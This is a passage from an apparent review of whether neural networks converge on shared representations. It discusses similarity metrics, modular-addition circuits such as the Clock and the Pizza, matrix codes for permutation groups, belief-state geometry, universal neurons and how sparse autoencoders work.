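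With a million pairs and k = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, but the trend came back when k was 1% of the collection. Even on the original 1,024 pairs, the trend seems to level off for recent models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models to see whether the line fitted to Huh's models could predict the agreement scores of newer and stronger ones. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average score. The predictions were somewhat better when capability was measured with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, or with the prediction of Wikipedia text, but recent models have nearly reached the top of those scales.

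This levelling off could mean that agreement has a ceiling, or that the image network is limiting it. Koepke's group saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since all four had the same kind of training. Nobody in this dispute has yet shown that the trend stops when both networks improve together.

### Neighbours, links and distances

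The trend in CKA may have disappeared because CKA covers the whole collection or because it uses distances, and Gröger's results fit either explanation. You et al. distinguished between the two by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

A minimum spanning tree joins the 1,024 photographs into one connected network with the smallest possible total length, using 1,023 links. Spaniels will mostly link to other spaniels, but some longer links must connect the dogs to the wolves and the animals to the vehicles. We can build the same kind of tree from a language model's representation of the captions and count how many links the two trees share.

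On the same 204 pairs of networks, shared links generally increased with capability, as shared neighbours did, and the trend remained after calibration. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. therefore rejected the idea that only local structure converges.

Their measure is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 points, at least 512 of the 1,023 links must be nearest-neighbour links, because one link can join at most two points to their nearest neighbours. A high correlation with the nearest-neighbour score is therefore partly a result of how the measure is constructed. Measuring how often the networks share the long links, such as those between animals and vehicles, would be more informative.

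You's group then asked whether the distances along the shared links matched too. They gave each link a weight of

w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. They applied the same weights to shared neighbours.

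| τ | Score kept, shared neighbours | Score kept, shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues describe τ = 0.01 as moderate, but it's demanding, because a 1% difference in length removes almost two thirds of the weight. The three percentages for neighbours are about what the formula would give if the lengths typically differed by 15–20%. (This rough estimate ignores the effects of calibration and of choosing the best layers.) That doesn't sound like a large disagreement, although neighbours of all sorts tend to be at similar distances in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

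The change in the trend is better evidence. As You's group required closer agreement between distances, the advantage of more capable models faded for both neighbours and links. They found the same pattern with video and text. So more capable networks do seem to agree more on what they place together, but any improvement in matching distances is much weaker.

The three sets of results are mostly compatible. Gröger, Koepke and You all find that shared neighbours increase with capability when k is about 1% of the collection, but they describe this differently. Gröger's group calls the structure local because ten neighbours are few, while Koepke's group calls it coarse because the nearest 1% of a varied collection may match only on a broad category such as "dogs". You's group finds that the structure extends across the collection, but tested only the original 1,024 pairs. Nobody has measured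 whether the trees still share their links in a collection of a million pairs.

Researchers disagree about why CKA lost its trend. Koepke and colleagues suggest that CKA and the nearest-neighbour score at k = 10 both reflect the same coarse overlap, but then it's unclear why only CKA would lose its trend after calibration. You's distinction between links and distances explains this better. Koepke's high CKA scores on ImageNet don't contradict Gröger's result, because two networks can have very similar representations without becoming more similar as they improve.

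Coarse agreement between networks gives the natural abstraction hypothesis considerable support. The hypothesis doesn't require two networks to choose the same ten nearest photographs from 15 million, since people who share the concept *dog* would also choose differently. But agreement on the nearest 1% of a collection can't show whether networks share more specific concepts, such as *spaniel*. Networks can also place the same photographs near each other without sharing a concept, just as two neurons can be correlated without detecting the same feature.

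### Language models compared with each other

Usama and Chang took a more sceptical view of convergence after comparing 16 language models on reasoning problems. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, fell from 0.875 to 0.274 once a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly. The drop was greater than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models. They concluded that language models encode a problem in similar ways but work towards an answer differently.

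These are raw CKA scores on 800 problems at most, so layer width could inflate them. A layer of Mistral-7B, one of the models, has 4,096 values. Two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise of that width would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs, and about 0.95 on the 200 or so in Usama and Chang's groups of hard and easy problems. Real activations have a lower chance level, but without calibration we can't tell how far 0.875 is above chance. The drop to 0.274 is harder to explain by width, since a model's layers normally have the same width.

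Untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Width alone doesn't explain this, because the nearest-neighbour score was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang inferred that training makes models less alike, and that much of their similarity comes from sharing the transformer architecture. The problems may also contribute to the similarity, because they came from four benchmarks with different formats, which even untrained networks would tend to separate.

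This is a serious warning about comparisons between language models, but it applies less to Huh's main experiment, which compares image networks with language models. Before training, the two have almost nothing in common, because one receives pixels and the other receives words. Comparing untrained and trained models also doesn't settle whether strong trained models are more alike than weak trained ones. Similarity could fall early in training, as networks stop depending on surface wording, and rise later.

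Usama and Chang also tested whether the shared information affects what models do. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers from its activations could predict another model's with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%, so the probe transferred only slightly. They then removed the directions in each model's activations that best predicted correctness. This changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 models had solved, but there were only five such problems. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed an average of 5.5% of answers across eight models, ranging from 3% to 7%.

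Deleting one attention head changed up to 63% of the answers in one model, so the models weren't simply hard to disrupt. But correctness is an odd choice of concept for this test. Whether a model will get a problem right is a fact about the model, and it may be able to answer without using that fact. Removing a concept that the problem depends on, such as which of two numbers is larger, would test more directly whether models use what they share.

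### Convergence on what?

Huh and colleagues used colours to test their idea that networks learn how often things occur together. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and placed colours that often appeared together close to each other. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between them in two language models. All the arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours, with similar shades close together. Pictures and text can therefore lead to similar layouts, although colour is an easy case because it has only three dimensions.

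*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because the distribution isn't a representation. Knowledge of the distribution would be one, but Huh's account doesn't explain that knowledge. The objection applies mainly to the broad wording of Huh's hypothesis, since the derivation specifies a definite target, the table of pointwise mutual information.

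*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network has a state that occurs when it sees dogs and also when it sees foxes in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dogs or dimly lit foxes". If a second network has the same state on the same photographs, the two will match perfectly, but we still won't know which of these the state represents. The paper suggests studying how a network uses the state in a task, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

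A more concrete proposal is that different networks assign the same attributes to the same things. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model an input's representation as a sum of a few attribute directions plus noise. In this model, every network represents a photograph using the same attributes, but each network has its own directions for them and weights them differently.

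One photograph shows a dog with a ball on a beach, a second shows a dog and a child on a beach, and a third shows a dog beside a lamp on a sofa. The first shares two attributes with the second and one with the third. If the attribute directions are perpendicular and each representation has length 1, a network that weights all attributes equally gives the first and second photographs a dot product of 0.67, and the first and third 0.33. In another network that gives *dog* three times the squared weight of each other attribute, the dot products are 0.8 and 0.6. The distances differ between the networks, but the second photograph is the first's nearer neighbour in both.

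Gröger and You found this pattern, and Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of it. If noise and overlap between attribute directions are small, inputs that share enough attributes must have similar representations, and inputs with sufficiently similar representations must share attributes. The result requires some limit on how much the weights vary. If a network gives almost all its weight to *dog*, it will treat a photograph that shares only the dog as more similar to the first than one that shares the beach and the ball. The model could also explain Koepke's result. Among 15 million photographs, a great many would share the same number of attributes with the first, and the weights and the noise would determine their order.

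To test the model, Bangachev's group collected 30 representations from language models, image networks and networks trained on both kinds of data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each, with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, and recomputed the nearest-neighbour scores from its features. Scores usually rose, especially between photographs and text. MAE, a type of image network that had been surprisingly unlike the others in Huh's experiments, now scored as much more similar to them. This suggests that networks can share features that a direct comparison of activations partly hides.

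Some of the improvement may come simply from removing what many inputs have in common. Bangachev and colleagues discarded features that were active on more than 10% of the inputs. They also found that subtracting each network's average representation, without any autoencoder, raised the scores for every pair. It would be useful to know how much the autoencoder adds once the average is subtracted. Their networks had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

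They also found that language models and text-embedding models (networks that turn a text into a single vector) agree more about common words than rare ones. Agreement fell in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, which is how the error in an average shrinks as more examples come in. The pattern held among words of the same grammatical type and among words that every model reads as a single token. Agreement between two networks also tended to rise with the size of the smaller of their two training sets. So some of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of having seen enough examples.

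### Translation without paired examples

Huh and colleagues predicted that convergence would let us translate between representations without being told which items correspond. Similarly, given two maps of the same country, one without names, we could identify the unnamed towns by matching the distances between towns, provided the pattern isn't too symmetrical. Translating representations this way would be a more demanding test of shared structure than a nearest-neighbour score, because computing that score requires knowing the pairs in advance.

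Two networks' representations are easier to match when some corresponding inputs are already known. Moschella and colleagues, whose earlier work Huh's group cites, described each text by its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts instead of by its activations. With matching reference texts in English and French, they could connect an encoder trained on English to a decoder trained on French without training a map between them.

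The harder version uses no pairs. Koepke and colleagues cite a method by Jha and colleagues (2025) that translates embeddings by cycle-consistency, which means that translating a vector into the other network's space and back should return the original. This isn't enough on its own, because a translator could turn every dog into a truck and every truck into a dog, and translating back would undo the mistake. So such methods usually also require the translated vectors, as a group, to resemble the second network's own. That helps only if the dogs and the trucks form different patterns, so success depends on the two spaces having similar shapes.

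Koepke's group also cites Schnaus and colleagues (2025), who matched images to words without any paired examples. The group says that this work covers restricted cases, such as image sets with only 100 categories, and that such results don't extend to realistic collections of photographs and text. The group's own measurements suggest a reason, since matching 100 categories may need only the coarse structure that image networks and language models share, whereas matching individual photographs to captions needs the fine structure on which they differ.

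Translation from one text model to another should be easier, because networks with the same kind of input kept much of their agreement even among 15 million items. Success would be evidence that text models converge, but little evidence about whether a network trained on photographs has arrived at the same representation. Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that a rotation or reflection can map between the representations of separately trained networks that match images with text. Such a map leaves every distance unchanged, so these networks appear to share distances as well as neighbours. But they also share a training objective, and each learns from both photographs and captions.

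## Do networks find the same solution to small problems?

A similarity score can show that two networks arrange their inputs alike, but not how either network computes its answers. If a task is small enough, researchers can run every possible input, follow the calculation from start to finish, and check whether a retrained network uses the same method.

### Adding around a clock

Most of this work uses modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

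The network memorised the training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it had learned a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified from its weights and activations.

The method places the numbers on circles. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to add the angles indirectly:

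cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A similar formula gives sin(x + y). Each candidate answer, at angle z, then gets the score cos(x + y − z). For 10 + 3, the right answer is 1 o'clock, which scores 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

Modulo 113, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one on a single circle, so the network uses several circles with different frequencies. A circle's frequency is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 112 winds around it. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, which puts 8 right beside 0, so an answer that's wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

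A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda's group deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, performance got clearly worse. When they deleted everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The circles therefore causally affect the network's output, which has not been shown for most extracted features.

Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same method but different frequencies:

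| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two of the five networks share more than one frequency, so most similarity scores between them would be very low. If all the circles are the same size, the CKA between the vectors that two networks assign to the 113 numbers is 0.22 for the original and seed 3, which share one frequency, and exactly 0 for the original and seed 1, which share none. Fitting a linear map between the vectors wouldn't raise the similarity much, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Nielsen's group constructed networks by hand that make near-identical predictions from unrelated representations. These five are close to a trained example of that, since they all had a test loss of about 0.0000002.

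The choice of frequency probably shouldn't count as a real difference, though. Doubling every number in a correct sum gives another correct sum, and so does multiplying by 3 or 4. Because 113 is prime, some multiplication of this kind turns any circle into any other. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer frequency 14 to frequency 2, just as the Gaussian causes of the dog photographs gave no reason to prefer one set of axes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes which frequencies emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some frequencies a head start.

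The task doesn't require smooth waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built partly or wholly from square waves also reach perfect accuracy if they are wide enough. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports waves of a few frequencies in recurrent networks too, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) finds sinusoidal weights after training with an algorithm quite different from the usual gradient descent. Together, these results are good evidence that networks converge on a structure that neither the inputs nor the labels specify.

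### The clock and the pizza

The formula for cos(x + y) multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, because an attention head multiplies each number's vector by a weight that depends on both numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention is held constant, so the network can only add the two vectors before its ReLU layer.

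The networks still solved the task, modulo 59, and still used circles, but they appeared to follow a different procedure. Instead of adding angles, they took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 0 and 1 all lie inside the circle at an angle of 15°, while the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. All four pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint.

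The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°. A ReLU layer computes absolute values easily, because |x| is the ReLU of x plus the ReLU of −x. The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it causes trouble when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 4 and 10 have their midpoint at the exact centre of the clock, and so do 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. A Pizza network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs.

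Only the Pizza's confidence should depend on the distance between a and b, so Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They scored each network on how little its confidence depended on that distance, with the Pizza expected to score near 0 and the Clock near 1. A network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%.

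They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and learned. Networks with weaker attention mostly behaved like the Pizza and those with stronger attention like the Clock, and the boundary between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks, perhaps because extra width benefits the rest of the network more. Some networks seemed to mix the two, with different circles following different procedures.

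Many successful networks had no clear circles. Only 34% of one-layer networks with perfect accuracy met the study's standard for circular embeddings (the vectors assigned to the input numbers), and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves. The standard may have missed some circles. It required each of the four strongest directions of variation to follow almost a single wave, and two circles of similar size could blend in those directions. Even so, not every trained network had learned the Clock or the Pizza.

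### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to split a sum into easier ones. Suppose we want to add 10 and 3 modulo 12. Their remainders on division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Their remainders on division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after we subtract 4. The answer is 1, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases.

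A prime such as 59 or 113 can't be split this way, but a network can do something similar by grouping numbers that lie close together on a circle. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, 105, 0 and 8 form a group. A neuron fires if the answer belongs to a certain group. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, so only the right answer belongs to a favoured group on every circle. The Clock and the Pizza would then be two ways of carrying out the same plan.

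This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose we pick the frequencies at random and want a 90% chance that the right answer will score higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. By McCracken and colleagues' theorem, five frequencies are enough modulo 59 and nine are enough modulo 5,900. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same kind of growth in trained networks with and without attention.

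Architecture still had a large effect on how many frequencies a network learns. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency, or 29 when the modulus is 59. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts this to a handful. McCracken's group discovered the effect but couldn't explain it.

When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, every architecture tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with it. At those frequencies, several numbers map to the same point, so the frequencies are no longer interchangeable. Networks seem more likely to learn the same features when the task favors some features over others.

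The abstract algorithm is a loose template, however. It requires a few random frequencies and neurons that pick out groups of nearby numbers, so almost any network with wave-like neurons of several frequencies will fit it. The main evidence is that the neurons are wave-like. In the first layer, a single wave in each input fitted most neurons well, whatever the architecture or depth. Networks without attention followed this pattern in every layer, and most kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced their neurons with the fitted waves. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in the sum a + b, so the architectures differed slightly even at this level.

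*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up led by the same researchers, challenges the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza directly. It starts from the wave-like form of a first-layer neuron before the ReLU, cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′), where θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal, trigonometry gives

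cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

All neurons of that frequency are then mixtures of the same two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. The follow-up checked a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had released. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation among neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the distribution of shifts was almost the same with learned attention as with constant attention. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

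One network without attention received the two vectors side by side instead of added together. Its two shifts were independent, so its neurons needed four dimensions and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The paper still counts this as the same class of solution, because adding matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. Flattening discards the order of the numbers, so 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 land on the same point. Order doesn't affect a sum, so the disc is the better abstraction.

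The follow-up shows that the first layers are much more alike than previously thought, but it doesn't fully explain Zhong's results. The dependence of confidence on distance was still 0.17 for networks with constant attention and 0.85 for those with learned attention. The networks must therefore differ after the first set of neurons or in the last 1% of variation, since even a small share of the variation can have a large effect. Nanda's group had found two attention heads that approximately multiplied coordinates, as the Clock requires. An independent replication would help, since largely the same people wrote the two 2025 papers.

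Whether these networks share a solution therefore depends on the level of description. They all represent numbers as points on circles and combine several circles to single out the answer. Which circles a network uses depends on the seed, while the number of circles and whether the first layer keeps the order of the inputs depend on the architecture. At an intermediate level of description, researchers disagree about whether the networks use two procedures or one.

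The right level at which to compare networks depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who found the frequency-14 circle in one network probably wouldn't find it in the next, but someone looking for circles of any frequency would find them in most of the networks in these studies. If larger networks are similar, a method of searching for features may carry over from one network to the next even if the specific features do not.

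### Shuffling five objects

Clock addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another group. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the result can depend on which comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks with one method. It assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. Mathematicians call this a representation, but "matrix code" avoids confusion with a network's representation of its inputs, which is unrelated. On the clock, each number's matrix is a rotation by its angle, and the method reduces to the one Nanda's group had found.

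For an input of two shuffles, a and b, the method has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix of the combined shuffle, ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is c's score.

The score is highest when c is ab itself, because undoing c then cancels ab exactly. In the standard code for five objects, the score is the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and no other shuffle scores more than 2. The sign code assigns each shuffle +1 or −1 according to whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is enough to rule out half of the candidates.

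Chughtai and colleagues examined one network in detail and found that it used these two codes, which together explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores. The network's embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, equal to the total number of entries in the two codes' matrices (16 and 1). The network learned the sign code after about 250 passes through the data and the standard code only after about 50,000.

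Networks with other architectures, trained on other groups, also used matrix codes. But which codes a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, where networks share general principles, and against strong universality, where they share the same features and circuits.

The variation matters more here than it did on the clock, where circles modulo a prime are interchangeable and the task gives no reason to learn one over another. The six useful codes for five objects differ in size, from a single number to a 6 × 6 matrix, and in how they separate the candidates. If training always found the best or simplest set of codes, we'd expect every seed to end up with the same ones.

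*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander, Yu and colleagues, offers a rival explanation. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions as Chughtai's group but found that the networks used cosets instead of matrix codes. A coset here is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as the 24 that put the first object in third place. A circuit can check whether ab belongs to that set by looking up where one shuffle sends the first object and where the other sends it next. Several such checks are enough to identify ab.

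The two accounts are more similar than they sound, at least for cosets of this kind. Suppose a network checks where ab puts each of the five objects, and gives each candidate one point for every object that it puts in the same place. The right answer gets 5 points, and every candidate's total is its standard-code score plus 1. So we can't tell from the scores whether the network multiplies matrices or checks cosets, and much of the structure in the embeddings would also look the same either way. To settle the dispute, researchers have to show how individual neurons combine the two inputs, which is also where the Clock and the Pizza are hardest to tell apart.

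McCracken's group regards cosets as the more general idea. They see a set of numbers that lie close together on a circle as an approximate coset, so networks that add and networks that shuffle do the same kind of computation. They conjecture that this holds for every mathematical group, but they haven't tested it on groups between those two extremes. The conjecture also has the same weakness as their template for addition, because a broad enough definition of a coset will fit many different circuits.

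### Predicting a hidden process

A sum or a shuffle has one correct answer, but the next word in a text usually can't be predicted with certainty. A sequence produced by a known random process would therefore be a closer comparison to language modeling. Suppose a machine cycles through three states, A, B and C, in that order. It prints 0 in state A, 1 in state B, and the result of a coin flip in state C. An observer sees the digits but not the states.

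An ideal observer tracks the belief state, which is the probability of each state given everything printed so far. Before any digit appears, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, the machine must have been in A, which always prints 0, or in C, which prints 0 half the time. That makes A twice as likely as C. The machine has since changed state, so it's now in B with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3.

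| Digits so far | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we draw a triangle with a corner for each state, every belief is a point in it. The process above has only these seven points, but other processes have infinitely many, which can form a fractal. The prediction is that some linear map will turn a trained network's activations after each digit into the right point of the triangle.

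This goes beyond saying that the network predicts well. Under three of the beliefs in the table, the next digit has the same 50% chance of being 0, but these beliefs lie at different points in the triangle because they lead to different predictions about later digits. For example, after 0, 1 the observer knows that the digit after next will be 0, while after 1, 0 there is only a 1-in-4 chance of that. A network that stored only its forecast of the next digit would merge the three points into one.

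The machine's state is also a natural latent of the process, because it satisfies both conditions of the theorem. Given the state at any moment, the digits before that moment are independent of those after it, and a long enough stretch of digits on either side reveals the state almost certainly. While the evidence is still incomplete, a network can have only the belief about the state. Finding the triangle in a network's activations would also show how the network encodes the state, which the theorem does not specify.

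The transformer experiments that Cifuentes cites partly support the prediction. They found belief-like structure in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Cifuentes doesn't say how close the fit was, and a good fit isn't hard to get. A map from hundreds of activations to a triangle can fit a small set of histories by chance. It can also fit because the activations record the last few digits, which determine the belief in a process this simple. A convincing test would use new histories, compare the fit with that of an untrained network, and check that the map separates beliefs that give the same next-digit forecast.

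Recurrent networks would be a good further test because they process past inputs very differently from transformers. If both learned the same triangle, it would be hard to attribute it to either architecture.

But they might agree on something other than the triangle. Cifuentes suspects that networks may tend to learn linear transducers rather than machines that track beliefs, because activations already form a linear space. The smallest linear machine for a given process is unique only up to an invertible linear map, which is the same freedom Roeder's theorem allows in the last layer. Two networks could therefore have the same machine without placing the same histories close together.

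### How far this carries over to large models

All these tasks have a known structure, and researchers found it in the networks largely because they knew what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation on all 12,769 sums, but nobody can list every possible sentence or photograph. They also say the analysis took a great deal of manual work. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that even other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have a known algorithm to compare the network with.

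Networks trained on small tasks can look more or less alike than networks trained on large ones. A network that learns only modular addition doesn't need its neurons for anything else, so a tidy shared solution may appear more readily than in a network that also handles other tasks. A language model needn't learn a separate circle for each kind of sum. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B used the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition, months and weekdays.

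On the other hand, much of the variation between seeds on the clock task exists because every circle works equally well. Natural data has no symmetry comparable to multiplying every number on the clock by 2, so networks trained on it have fewer equivalent features to choose between. The shuffling results are therefore more worrying for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the features in that task do differ and networks trained from different seeds still used different ones.

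## Can single abstractions be extracted reliably?

The researchers who took apart the clock-adding networks knew to look for circles. For most of what a language model represents, researchers have no such clue, so they need a procedure that finds features from the activations alone. Many use a sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. But rerunning it on the same activations with a different random seed produces a noticeably different set of features.

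### Why single neurons mix features

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so the simplest approach, listing each neuron as one abstraction, is unreliable. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues (2022) attributed this to superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

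Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: cat faces, car fronts and printed letters. It could encode them as the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), which are 120° apart. The second neuron's activation is then 0.5 for both a cat face and a car front, so that neuron alone isn't enough to distinguish them. But the dot product of the layer's activations with the cat-face direction is 1 for a cat face and −0.5 for either of the other features, and a ReLU turns −0.5 into zero, so the result is positive only for cat faces.

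This fails when features occur together. A cat in front of a car produces the activations (0, 1), from which both features read as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most things in a photograph or sentence. It also gets easier with more neurons, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

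Some neurons do respond to only one thing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, guessed that these would be the ones that recur across seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. With so many pairs, some correlations will be high by chance, so they took each neuron's highest correlation with a neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if this difference, averaged over the other models, was more than 0.5.

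Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed (about 1.3%), compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, such as a year. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages of training, and that deleting them made the models' predictions worse. By contrast, Bali and colleagues had found that the attention heads that recurred least tended to matter most.

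Gurnee and colleagues chose easy conditions, comparing networks with the same architecture and the same data, and at least 95% of neurons still had no counterpart. Superposition makes this less surprising, because if features are directions spread over many neurons, two networks can have the same features but hardly any matching neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for those directions. Let h be the activations of one layer for one token, which is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The autoencoder computes

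z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, has one row for each entry in a large dictionary. It gives every entry a score, and the sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction for each entry. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry's resulting score, plus a constant. Most papers call the entries features, but "entry" is the safer word because it is an open question how well the entries correspond to the network's own features.

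In its original form, the autoencoder uses a ReLU as its sparsity rule and trains to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries. Neither term specifies what an entry should mean. Researchers hope that the loss is lowest when the entries match the features that the network combined to produce the activations.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate every entry it uses. If the right amount of an entry is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest scores. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead sets a score to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

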